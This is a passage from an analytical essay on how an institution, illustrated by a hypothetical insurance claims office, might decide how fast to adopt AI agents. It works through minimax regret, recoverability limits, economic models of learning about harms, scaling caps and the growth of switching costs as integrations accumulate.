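The office rejects E but switches from B to A, even though A and B are unchanged. E has only raised the standard against which the office measures them in the sound state.

Decision theorists call this a failure of the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and Savage's critics have pointed it out since the 1950s. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in at least one state, adding another option with suitable payoffs can make it the minimax-regret choice. A supplier who wanted to sell A would therefore gain from a rival's absurd offer, or from arranging one. Maximin avoids this problem because, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes, adding or removing options never changes how it ranks the others. The constraint also avoids it, because the office tests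 each architecture against a fixed limit.

Approving projects separately causes a related problem. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, each of two identical projects costs 3 in one scenario, and leaving it out costs 4 in the other. Each project is worth doing when considered alone, because a maximum regret of 3 is better than 4. When the two are considered together, the maximum regret is 6 for doing both, 8 for doing neither, and 4 for doing just one. If an institution's departments each applied the rule to their own AI project, they would approve both, but a board considering the projects together would approve only one. Maximin gives the same inconsistent answers in this example.

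Defenders of minimax regret have several replies. The economist Jörg Stoye found eight axioms that together imply the rule. Under one of them, which Anderson and Zachary describe, a new option that is no better than some existing option in any state cannot change the choice unless it is itself selected. *Maximin Safety* (2015) concludes that the rule is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which adding a plainly inferior product makes a similar one look attractive. E is not a decoy, because it is the best option if the system is sound. The office would need to examine only offers with the highest promised payoff in some state, and it could discard any that it could not or would not accept.

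Comparing each option with the median payoff in a state, instead of the best, also helps. This rule, *median regret*, selects B on the claims office's original payoffs and still selects B after E is added, because one extreme payoff barely moves the median. Anderson and Zachary's result about added options does not hold for median regret.

Completely removing a regret rule's dependence on third options would bring probabilities back. Anderson and Zachary prove that any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets, and whose ranking of two options never depends on a third, is equivalent to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. Manski would not regard this as decisive, because he judges a rule by the consequences of following it, not by whether it satisfies appealing axioms. But even by that standard, an institution that invites competing bids should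 worry about the dependence, since bidders can learn how it chooses.

### Swapping arbitrary probabilities for an arbitrary list

Both rules also depend heavily on which states the institution lists. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that changing the list can markedly change the chosen action, even when the options, payoffs and rule stay the same. Anderson and Zachary argue that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Under fairly general conditions, when planners set *n* quantities that can vary continuously, such as the capacities of several power lines, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer, however many the planners studied.

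In the claims office example, a fault shared by both suppliers during a storm surge can disqualify B under the constraint. It can also change the choice under minimax regret. If that failure would cost A 200 million, B 60 million, C 10 million and D nothing, B's maximum regret rises to 60 million and the rule selects C, even if the failure has a probability of one in 10,000.

Adding an optimistic scenario can also change which option the regret rule selects. Suppose a manager adds a boom in which A earns 250 million, B 80 million, C 20 million and D nothing. B's maximum regret becomes 170 million, and the rule selects A. The constraint would still exclude A, however many far-fetched successes were added.

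Great Britain's electricity system shows the problem in official use. The National Energy System Operator uses a version of minimax regret called "Least Worst Regret" to recommend how much generating capacity the government should buy. The rule measures the cost of buying too little by the value of the electricity consumers would lose, and the cost of buying too much by the price of new capacity. For 2027/28 the operator recommended buying 5.0 gigawatts in the auction held a year ahead. That included 0.4 gigawatts added to the rule's result, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026). The panel explains that the operator now relies more on simulations and tests fewer separate scenarios, and that it added the extra capacity to keep the target as cautious as before. The operator therefore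 already had a view of how much caution was right and adjusted the rule's result to match it.

### Policies that the office can revise

Each option so far has been a single choice for the whole planning period, but an institution can also compute regret for policies, including ones that respond to what it learns. *A Minimax Regret Analysis of Flood Risk Management Strategies Under Climate Change* (van der Pol, Gabbert and colleagues, 2017) does this for dike heights and floodplain development in a conceptual model. If planners can change their investments after learning more about the climate, a different investment is best today. The results suggest that these adaptive solutions are more robust than those from a one-off analysis.

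For the claims office, the revisable policy is again to start with B and drop the backup after a good first year. In the version where A earns 200 million, this policy would earn about 145 million if the system is sound. As before, it would lose 20 million if the fault surfaces in the first year and 155 million if it surfaces later.

| Policy | Sound | Fault surfaces in first year | Fault surfaces later | Maximum regret, first-year faults only | Maximum regret, both kinds of fault |
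|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A throughout | 200 | −150 | −150 | 150 | 150 |
| B throughout | 35 | −20 | −20 | 165 | 165 |
| B, then A after a good year | 145 | −20 | −155 | 55 | 155 |

Minimax regret never selects C or D, whose maximum regrets are 185 and 200 million. If every serious fault surfaces in the first year, it selects the revisable policy. The recoverability constraint selects the same policy, which never loses more than 20 million and has the highest expected value of those that meet the constraint. The constraint then adds nothing, because minimax regret already favours a policy that can be reversed until the office has learned what it needs to know.

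If faults can also surface later, the two rules again give different answers. Minimax regret selects A by a small margin, and the constraint selects B throughout. Recoverability therefore matters most when evidence of a fault may arrive after the institution has given up its fallback. It also covers things a payoff table can easily miss, such as whether anyone has the authority to order a return to the fallback.

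*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) examines another difficulty, which arises when a policy can be revised. Regret compares each option with the others available, so the institution must decide whether to keep counting options it has given up. Suppose both kinds of fault are possible, the office started with B and the first year went well. At the outset, the office preferred dropping the backup after a good year, with a maximum regret of 155 million, to keeping it, with 165 million. That ranking stands if the office still counts the options it gave up. But if it compares only the two remaining choices, dropping the backup has a maximum regret of 135 million and keeping it 110 million, so the office abandons its plan.

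Halpern and Leung show that counting forgone opportunities prevents such reversals when nobody learns anything in between. When information does arrive, as it does here, counting them is still necessary, but beliefs must also meet a further condition. An expected-value maximiser who updates probabilities in the standard way never has this problem. In Lim and Park's partial remedy, the decision maker assigns probabilities to the data that might come in, but not to the underlying states, and can then apply a cautious rule to the uncertainty that remains. The claims office might find it easier to estimate how often an audit will flag a system than how often a system will be faulty. But the remedy gives up the main attraction of minimax regret, that it needs no probabilities.

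### Robust decision-making

Planners usually apply these rules to more than two possible futures. Researchers, mostly at the RAND Corporation, developed *robust decision-making*, which uses computer models to test candidate plans against hundreds or thousands of futures. Analysts look for the conditions in which a plan fails, improve it and test it again. They may compare plans by regret, by whether the results are good enough across most futures, or by how many options each plan leaves open, which is the idea behind Rosenhead's measure.

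In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied minimax regret to climate policy. They assembled 100 models of the climate and the economy from published components, found the best emissions path under each, and tested all 100 paths in all 100 models. The path with the smallest maximum regret reached full decarbonisation in 2050. A path chosen to maximise expected welfare, with every model treated as equally likely, did so nearly thirty years later.

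The gap arises because emitting too much carbon is a much worse mistake than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was fifteen times as high. The worst cases came mainly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and experts disagree about whether it does. Removing those models could change the answer considerably.

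Rennels and colleagues also ranked the paths by average regret, and the path with the lowest average again decarbonised fully in 2050. They take this as a sign that the result does not depend on looking only at the worst case. But if regret and welfare are measured in the same units, minimising average regret with equal weights should favour the same policies as maximising average welfare. Some of the thirty-year gap may therefore come from how the study measured regret, or from comparing only 100 candidate paths.

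The claims office could use robust decision-making to improve B instead of only ranking it. It could vary how long a fault stays hidden, how many claims arrive while staff are switching suppliers and how many trained people remain, and look for the combinations in which B's loss exceeds 30 million. If most of them involved a surge in claims, the office would know to arrange extra staff before giving up B for C. The recovery tolerance is the standard for "good enough" here, and the office can find B's weak points without estimating how likely each one is.

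These rules can be combined with probabilities. The British panel supports a hybrid in which planners use probability distributions for things they can estimate statistically, such as demand, outages and weather, and separate scenarios for structural changes and special events. A claims office could likewise estimate its agents' ordinary error rate from a few months of audits, and treat serious hidden faults as separate scenarios with a limit on losses.

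## The case for adopting early, and how harms are learned

The claims office's payoff table gives D, staying without AI, a payoff of zero whether or not the system is sound, which makes D look safe. People who favour early commitment dispute this. They argue that an institution learns things from using AI that no test would teach it, and that it falls further behind the longer it waits. They add that keeping an exit open costs money, which is wasted if the system is sound. They therefore think the office should integrate AI deeply now and correct harms as they appear.

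### What use can teach

A small trial is likely to miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one claim in 10,000, a trial of 500 claims has about a 5% chance of including an affected claim, while a year of ordinary work with 50,000 claims has a chance above 99%. Staff would still have to notice the fault when it occurred.

Other harms depend on how people respond to the system. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that tests can at best identify the direct effects of AI, before people have adjusted to it. In schools, generative AI may make assessment harder and demotivate students, but over time it may also give them new, personalised ways to learn. A short test could detect the harm and miss the benefit. In the claims office, claimants might work out which wording gets a claim approved, but they would have little reason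 to try until the agents were deciding real claims.

Staff learn from use as well. Tewari notes that a firm may learn more from full deployment than from a pilot, because full deployment exposes it to production conditions. McElheran (2025) concludes that the economic impact of AI may disappoint at first, particularly where older, established firms dominate. An office that expects a slow start has a reason to begin early, but also to keep the old process going in the meantime.

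These arguments support using AI, and the office uses it under both A and B. The agents settle the same claims either way, so the office would find the same rare faults and does not need to give up the backup to learn from use.

The argument for A over B has to be financial. The backup costs 15 million if the system is sound, and A has the higher expected value as long as the probability of a fault is below 10.3%. Staff may also work harder to make a new process succeed when they cannot return to the old one. If that raised A's payoff in the sound state from 50 to 55 million, the break-even probability would rise to 13.3%. This is a real advantage, but it would not help an office that could not survive the loss from a fault under A.

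### The deferral trap

The fullest argument that waiting makes things worse is *The Deferral Trap* (2026), a University of Maryland white paper by David Mussington, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It opens with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic described in April 2026 but chose not to release publicly because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare before less careful groups had similar models.

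Mussington accepts that AI systems can be opaque and dangerous, but rejects the assumption that waiting is safe. According to *The deferral trap*, SC Media's summary of the argument, delay adds to an institution's risk. Attackers adopt useful tools on their own schedule, so defenders who wait fall behind. Staff learn to evaluate AI outputs and detect failures by working with them, so an institution that waits doesn't build this expertise. It also has less influence over the standards that others are writing. An institution that waits because it wants to adopt AI responsibly therefore loses the capacity to do so.

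This argument is most convincing for cyber defence, where an opponent is actively looking for weaknesses. Mussington's examples are attacks on critical infrastructure, including Volt Typhoon, in which hackers linked to China gained access to US networks that they could later use for disruption. A claims office faces milder threats, such as fraudsters who use AI to forge evidence. But it also gains by waiting, since later models may be better and cheaper, and other insurers will have already made some of the mistakes. Whether delay hurts the office overall depends on whether the threats grow faster than the benefits of waiting.

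Mussington's alternative, "governed adoption", is very different from architecture A. It requires people to exercise judgement before the institution produces or acts on consequential outputs. Staff must be able to trace each output to its sources, sensitive material must stay in environments the institution controls, and records must survive changes of system and personnel. Agents that settle claims on their own would fail the requirement for human judgement, so the claims office would end up with something close to C. The white paper makes a good argument against staying at D for long, but it doesn't support scrapping the old process.

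### When the status quo has a bad worst case

The claims office's table can also include the cost of not adopting. Suppose competitors adopt the AI. If it is sound, they take customers from any office that has not adopted it, and that office loses 30 million. If it is faulty, the competitors suffer the fault and the office loses nothing. The payoffs below are in millions, relative to the office's position today, and those for A, B and C are unchanged.

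| Architecture | Sound | Faulty | Worst payoff | Maximum regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. One supplier, old process gone | +50 | −150 | −150 | 150 |
| B. Second supplier, old process usable | +35 | −20 | −20 | 20 |
| C. AI advises only | +15 | −5 | −5 | 35 |
| D. No adoption | −30 | 0 | −30 | 80 |

Once the table includes what happens to people who go without AI, maximin selects C instead of D, so even the most pessimistic rule leads to some use of AI. Minimax regret still selects B. By expected value, D is the best choice only if the probability of a fault is above 90%, compared with 75% before.

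The recoverability constraint can also rule out D, as the epidemic example showed. Under the 25 million limit the office used for its recovery scores, D now fails along with A, while the losses from B and C are within the limit.

The office could recover from waiting if its customers would come back as soon as it adopted AI, but not if they had signed long contracts elsewhere, or if it had shrunk and lost its best staff. Delay can also cause permanent losses for people outside the office. If the agents would have paid valid claims faster and more accurately than staff do, adopting AI two years later would not help a claimant who lost a home while waiting for payment.

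Managers could exaggerate the losses from waiting to push a deployment through, just as they could leave failures off the list. Anyone who adds such a loss to the table should therefore have to say which customers or skills the office would lose, by when, and why it could not get them back.

### If time reveals the harm

How fast an institution should adopt AI also depends on how it would find out about harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each use an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome the paper calls a disaster. If this happens, sectors using the new technology try to switch back, but some can't.

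The condition for adopting the new technology in one sector uses these quantities:

- *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ.
- α is the sector's comparative advantage in using the new technology, so the sector produces α*Q*ₙ with it and *Q*ₒ without it.
- *d* is the damage after a disaster for each unit of the new technology's quality.
- *r* is the discount rate, and *h* is the chance of a disaster in the coming year.
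- η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.

An income that starts at *Q* and grows at rate *g* for ever has a present value of *Q*/(*r* − *g*). After a disaster, a sector that uses the old technology is therefore worth *Q*ₒ/(*r* − *g*ₒ). A sector stuck with the new one is worth (α − *d*)*Q*ₙ/(*r* − *g*ₙ), which is negative if the damage exceeds the output. The difference between the two is the loss from being stuck. Adoption is worthwhile if this year's gain exceeds the expected loss:

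α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *h* × η × [ *Q*ₒ/(*r* − *g*ₒ) − (α − *d*)*Q*ₙ/(*r* − *g*ₙ) ]

Take a comparative advantage of 1, qualities of 1.2 and 1, damage of 2, a discount rate of 5%, and growth of 3% for the new technology and 1% for the old. The yearly gain is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. The old technology is worth 1/0.04 = 25, and being stuck with the new one is worth −1.2/0.02 = −60, so the loss from being stuck is 85. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, the condition becomes

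0.2 > 0.01 × η × 85

which holds only if η is below about 24%. The sector should adopt only if its chance of being able to switch back is above about 76%.

In the model, the only reason for caution is that the sector might get stuck with the new technology. If the sector could always switch back, η and the right side would both be zero, and it should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive.

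The required chance of escape falls with each year that passes without a disaster, because the technology becomes more likely to be safe and its lead over the old one grows. A 1% yearly hazard matches Acemoglu and Lensman's starting point, which is a 20% probability that a disaster will ever come and, if one is coming, a 5% chance of it each year. With the numbers above, the sector could accept a 44% chance of being stuck after five years without a disaster and 72% after ten.

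The economy as a whole does best to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors that would suffer the least damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back after a disaster, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

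Faster progress can slow adoption down, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when benefits grow quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up little. In the worked example, raising the new technology's growth from 3% to 4% lowers the acceptable chance of being stuck from 24% to 14%. In sectors where the damage is small compared with output, faster progress speeds adoption up instead.

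A private firm would adopt sooner than society would want if others bear some of the damage. If the firm in the example bore only half, it would count the loss from being stuck as 25 instead of 85, and would adopt even if the chance of never getting out were as high as 80%. An institution that leaves claimants' losses out of its calculation makes the same error.

Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on the model's assumptions. The most important one for early adopters is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used. They also acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

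### If use reveals the harm

Gans changes that assumption in a model where a planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period and, if the AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The AI is harmful with probability *p*, and β is the weight on the second period. If the AI is harmful, the chance that the harm shows in the first period equals the share of AI adopted, rising from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

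Suppose first that adoption is reversible. A planner who adopts fully expects *b* − *pd* in the first period. In the second, the planner keeps the AI if it has proved harmless, which has probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise drops it. Full adoption is worthwhile if

*b* − *pd* + β(1 − *p*)*b* ≥ 0

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* ≤ (1 + β)*b* / (*d* + β*b*)

With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the threshold to 0.61, but the payoff in the draft's proof implies a plus sign.

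Without learning, the planner would adopt only if *p* were at most *b*/*d*, which is 25%. Between 25% and 39%, the planner therefore adopts AI that is more likely than not to be harmless but has a negative expected payoff in the first period. At 35%, for example, the planner accepts an expected loss of 0.4 in the first period to find out whether the AI is harmful, and expects to gain 0.585 in the second.

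If adoption is irreversible, the planner must keep whatever share *x* was adopted in the first period, even after learning that it does harm. If no harm shows, the planner moves to full adoption. The expected value is

*x*(*b* − *pd*) + β[ (1 − *px*)*b* − *p*(1 − *x*)*d* − *px*²(*d* − *b*) ]

The terms in square brackets are the second period's benefit when there has been no warning, the damage that arrives without a warning, and the continuing loss on the share the planner is stuck with. Raising *x* slightly changes the value by

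*b* − *pd* + β*p*(*d* − *b*)(1 − 2*x*)

Full adoption is optimal if this is still at least zero when *x* is 1, which requires

*p* ≤ *b* / [ *d* + β(*d* − *b*) ]

With the same numbers, the threshold is 1/6.7, or about 0.15. Above it the planner should adopt only part of the AI, and at 25% the best share is half. From about 29% even the best share has a negative value, so the planner adopts nothing. (The draft's formula puts this last cutoff at 33%.)

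Gans uses the term "lab learning" for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people can discover harm without adopting the technology. The table shows the share of AI that the planner should adopt in the first period of Gans's two-period model under each assumption. In the columns for time, one period of waiting reveals any harm for certain.

| Probability of harm | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, irreversible | Time reveals harm, reversible | Time reveals harm, irreversible |
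|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 27% | 100% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 35%, a planner who can reverse adoption should adopt everything at once if only use reveals harm, but nothing yet if time reveals it. When time reveals harm, the planner waits one period and then adopts if the AI is safe. But when only use reveals it, a planner who adopts nothing never learns whether the AI is safe, and so never adopts it even if it is harmless.

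Gans models only the two extremes of reversibility, but the same model can include Acemoglu and Lensman's η, the probability that the planner cannot reverse adoption. If that probability is 25%, full adoption is optimal up to a 34% probability of harm. If it is 50%, the limit is 25%, the same as with no learning. Learning by use therefore raises the limit for full adoption only if the planner is more likely than not to be able to reverse. When reversal is less likely than that, learning may still justify partial adoption. At a 27% probability of harm, a planner who can never reverse should adopt 45% in order to learn, but would adopt nothing if there were no learning.

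### Where the claims office would learn

Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman on most of the logic. They disagree on the factual question of whether people learn about harms as time passes or by using the technology, and the answer differs from one harm to another. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's study, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. However, laboratory testing may well reveal a security flaw in a model.

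A single office is also in a different position from Gans's planner, who decides for everyone. If hundreds of insurers already use the same model, their experience will reveal many of its faults whether or not this office joins them, so the office can learn about those faults by waiting. But Gans observes that people tend to do too little of the learning that also benefits others. If every insurer waits for the rest, the faults stay hidden, which is a reason for regulators or trade bodies to share the costs and results of early trials.

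Other insurers' experience won't reveal every fault, because their data, customers and ways of handling complaints differ from the office's. A fault that arises from the office's own records will appear only when the office uses the system. The office could sort the failures on its list by whether the evidence would come from laboratory tests, other insurers or its own claims. Only the failures it would discover through its own claims give it a reason to adopt early.

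*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a way to learn before full release. A regulator first decides whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or should go through a sandbox, a controlled trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. In the paper's model, this two-stage policy achieves the best outcome for society. In practice, it would work only for harms that show up in the sandbox. The office could run the agents on past claims and compare their decisions with those of staff. This would reveal many wrongful refusals, but not how claimants would change their behaviour.

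### Harms that surface late

Faster adoption helps an institution learn only if the harm appears while the institution can still respond. Some technologies were already widespread when people recognised their harms. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, notes that the chemist Thomas Midgley was responsible for both freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, and anti-knock petrol, which spread lead pollution. Governments forced a switch from both to alternatives that cost more at the time.

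Switching was harder in other cases. Electric and petrol cars competed at the start of the twentieth century and petrol won. People have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but a significant move to electric cars began only recently. Light-water nuclear reactors became dominant after the US chose them for submarines, although heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. People did learn about the harms of these technologies by using them, but by then a great deal depended on them.

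In Gans's two-period model, late discovery of harm lowers the threshold for adopting fully, even when adoption is reversible. The threshold falls from 39% to about 30% if even full adoption has only a 50% chance of revealing harm in the first period. If harm never shows in that period, the threshold is 25%, and the planner no longer has any reason to adopt early in order to learn.

Some harms can be discovered only through both use and time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning and give the example of a side effect that becomes visible only after enough time has passed. More use cannot replace waiting in such cases, and it increases the damage. Suppose the agents wrongly refuse 1% of claims, and the pattern becomes clear only after two years, when appeals reach the courts. An office that gave them 50,000 claims a year would by then have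 1,000 wrongful refusals to repair, while one that gave them 10,000 a year would have 200.

The loss of human skill is another slow harm, and it can remove the option of going back to doing the work without AI. Afrouzi and Blanco (2026) model an economy in which workers learn by doing tasks, some later become managers, and automation changes which tasks are left to learn from. In their model, cheaper technology raises welfare when people learn a lot, but when they learn little, it can push the economy into a "human-capital trap". A claims office could appear to do well for years while experienced staff corrected the AI agents, and discover the problem only when those staff retired and nobody else had learned the work.

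### How fast to go when an exit exists

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit, a cap on how far a firm can scale up a technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives from use or the passage of time. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap gives the best guaranteed outcome across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences they consider. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to carry out later. If the firm goes slower than the cap, society is no worse off than if the regulator had controlled the technology directly.

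Their model assumes that scaling up can't be reversed, which is the hardest case. A board supervising a manager who wants quick savings has a similar problem and could use a similar cap. At the claims office, the board might let the manager give the agents up to a fifth of claims at first, then raise the limit as audits, complaints and appeals come in. In a 2024 commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans likewise recommends small-scale experiments that identify harms while people can still limit the damage.

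The right cap would depend on the architecture. Under B the office can take claims back from the agents, so it can start by giving them a larger share, especially of claims where mistakes show quickly and can be corrected with money. Under A it would have to keep whatever share it had converted, and both models imply that it should convert less. An institution that has paid for a working exit can therefore move faster than one that has not, at least while the exit still works and its cost has not risen with each new integration.

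A year of heavy use may be enough to establish how often the agents misread a medical report, and the office could then reasonably let them read every report. But a year is too short to learn much about appeals that take two years or staff skills that take ten years to disappear, so the office should be slower to give up its ability to stop using the agents than to expand their work.

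## How switching costs build up with each integration

The claims office chose B partly because it could move to a second supplier after a fault. That move becomes more expensive each time the office connects the agents to another part of its work, such as payments, letters to claimants or fraud checks. Each of these *integrations* may look worthwhile on its own, but together they can make switching so expensive that B is hardly easier to recover from than A, even though nobody decided to give up the backup.

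### How choices become hard to undo

Switching costs arise when a buyer has made an investment that suits only one seller and would have to make it again for another, as Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics. Some are *learning* costs, which arise only the first time a buyer switches to a product, so someone who has learned to use both products can move between them without further learning costs. Others are *transactional* costs, such as returning rented equipment and renting it elsewhere, which recur with every switch.

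An office that has tested a second supplier's model and trained staff to use it has already done much of the learning needed to switch. After a fault, it would still have to transfer its open claims to the second supplier, and transfer them back if it later returned to the first.

An institution is *locked in* when switching costs keep it with a choice it would not make if it were starting over. A whole market can also become locked in. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies, X and Y, that become more valuable as more people adopt them. Half the buyers naturally prefer X, half prefer Y, and they arrive in random order.

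Suppose buyers value the technology they prefer at 10 and the other at 6, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a technology's value. A buyer who prefers X will choose Y if Y's lead is greater than

(10 − 6) / 0.5 = 8 adopters

From then on everyone chooses Y, so its lead keeps growing. With these numbers, one technology gets that far ahead after 81 adopters on average, and which one does depends on the order in which adopters happened to arrive. The winner may be the worse technology in the long run, and a small tax or subsidy can no longer change the outcome.

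A single institution is closer to the case that Arthur considers most common in practice. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. By the time conditions change, users and other equipment have adapted to the technology, so better alternatives cannot get started. One of Arthur's examples is the narrow gauge of British railways.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes a similar pattern with the standard typewriter keyboard. Typists needed skills that matched the machines, the system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and retraining was expensive. By the 1890s, changing a keyboard layout had become cheaper and retraining typists had become more expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. If software becomes cheap to rewrite, staff habits may likewise become the largest part of what it costs an institution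 to leave an AI system.

David cites US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak keyboard raised typing speed enough to pay for retraining within ten days. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) notes that Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the details. Klemperer replies that, whether or not Dvorak is better, there was a chance in the 1800s that someone would develop a superior keyboard, and it is unclear what could have persuaded typists to wait for it. An institution choosing an AI supplier has the same difficulty, since it cannot know which supplier will be best in three years.

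### Whether suppliers pay for lock-in in advance

Lock-in does not always leave buyers worse off, because suppliers compete to win customers who will be profitable once locked in. Farrell and Klemperer show this with two identical suppliers and two periods. Serving the buyer costs *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and changing supplier costs the buyer *s*.

In the second period, the rival offers a price of *c*₂. The current supplier can charge almost *c*₂ + *s*, because the buyer would have to pay *s* to leave. Both suppliers foresee this profit, and in competing for it they push the first price down to *c*₁ − *s*. The buyer's total is then

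(*c*₁ − *s*) + (*c*₂ + *s*) = *c*₁ + *c*₂

With costs of 10 in each period and a switching cost of 4, the buyer pays 6 in the first period and 14 in the second. The total is 20, the same as the buyer would have paid without switching costs.

In this model the discount even covers a forced move. A buyer who has to leave pays the rival 10 and spends 4 on switching, which again comes to 14. An AI deployment could differ in several ways:

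- **The switching cost may grow.** If new integrations raise it from 4 to 12 and the supplier did not expect this, a buyer who leaves pays 22 in the second period but received a discount of only 4.
- **The rival may raise its price.** After a serious fault, many of the supplier's customers may need a replacement at the same time.
- **The buyer may have spent the discount.** An office that treats a low introductory price as a saving has nothing set aside for leaving.

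The discount also covers only the cost of switching, not the harm that a fault does before the office leaves.

Even without a fault, buyers often receive less than full compensation for switching costs. According to Klemperer, these costs raise suppliers' profits in most theoretical models, partly because suppliers focus on their own customers and compete less for each other's. The limited laboratory evidence supports this, but there is little convincing evidence from real markets. Low early prices can also distort what people buy. Klemperer notes that when printers are cheap and ink is expensive, buyers may choose too elaborate a printer and then use it too little.

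The pricing of some Chinese AI models may follow this pattern. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download their numerical parameters and run them. In a November report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes leading Chinese developers sustaining heavy losses, with state support, while offering prices that American developers struggle to match. As more businesses adopt the models, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. An institution can usually keep running a version it has already downloaded, so new terms are more likely to affect its use of later versions.

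### What an institution has to move

Replacing a model can involve much more than changing its name in a settings file.

| What has to move | Why it can be difficult |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Staff wrote the instructions for one model, and another may follow them differently. |
| Tests | The tests may reflect the current model's usual answers and mistakes. |
| Data | The supplier may hold case histories, search indexes or a customised model in its own format. |
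| Tools | The agents may reach payment and document systems through the supplier's software. |
| Permissions | Security staff have to approve the new supplier's access to each system. |
| Contracts | The old contract may require notice or minimum payments, and the new one needs negotiating. |
| Staff habits | Staff know which of the current model's answers to doubt. |

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists several of these items: conversation history, configured tool connections, prompt libraries and tests tuned to particular models. Laws may limit what a supplier can charge a departing customer, but the customer would still have to do the rest of the work of switching.

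Staff habits are the easiest item to overlook. After a year, a claims handler might know that the agents often misread handwritten medical notes, and check those carefully. A new model would make different mistakes, and the handler would need time to learn where they were.

Dependence can also build up through convenience. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, gives the example of PL/SQL, a programming language for Oracle databases. Standard SQL works on other databases, but companies wrote decades of business rules in PL/SQL and would have had to rewrite those rules to leave Oracle.

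*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) warns that AI-written software may include one provider's services before developers have decided which provider to use. If later code builds on those services, the office may already be partly locked in when it compares suppliers. It could reduce this risk by checking AI-written code for services that only one provider offers.

### Why each integration can cost more than the last

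A simple model shows how separately reasonable decisions can make leaving too expensive. Suppose moving one integration costs 1 unit, and each pair of integrations adds 0.1 because staff have to check that the two still work together. If the fraud check feeds into payments, for example, staff have to test both after a move. The cost of moving *n* integrations is then

*n* + 0.1 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Moving 10 integrations takes 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 units, and moving 40 takes 40 + 78 = 118. Quadrupling the number of integrations therefore raises the switching cost about eightfold.

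Suppose also that each integration is worth 0.3 units to the office and the chance of having to leave is 10%. Adding the *n*th integration raises the cost of leaving by 1 + 0.1(*n* − 1), so it is worthwhile if

0.3 > 0.1 × [1 + 0.1(*n* − 1)]

The two sides are equal when *n* is 21, so the office should stop at about that number.

| Integrations | Cost of leaving | Cost added by the last one | Expected net benefit |
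|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 14.5 | 1.9 | 1.55 |
| 21 | 42 | 3.0 | 2.10 |
| 27 | 62.1 | 3.6 | 1.89 |
| 40 | 118 | 4.9 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 172.5 | 5.9 | −2.25 |

A team that counts only its own migration always approves the next integration, because the benefit of 0.3 exceeds the expected cost of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. By the 41st integration, the expected cost of leaving equals the total benefit. The office could prevent this by charging each team for everything its integration adds to the cost of leaving, or by having one person approve every integration.

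The same growth can make B fail the recoverability test. Suppose a unit is 100,000, and B's loss of 20 million consists of 19 million in harm from the fault and about 1 million for moving seven integrations. The office's loss limit of 25 million leaves 6 million, or 60 units, for the move. Moving 26 integrations costs 58.5 units and 27 costs 62.1, so the 27th would push the total loss over the limit.

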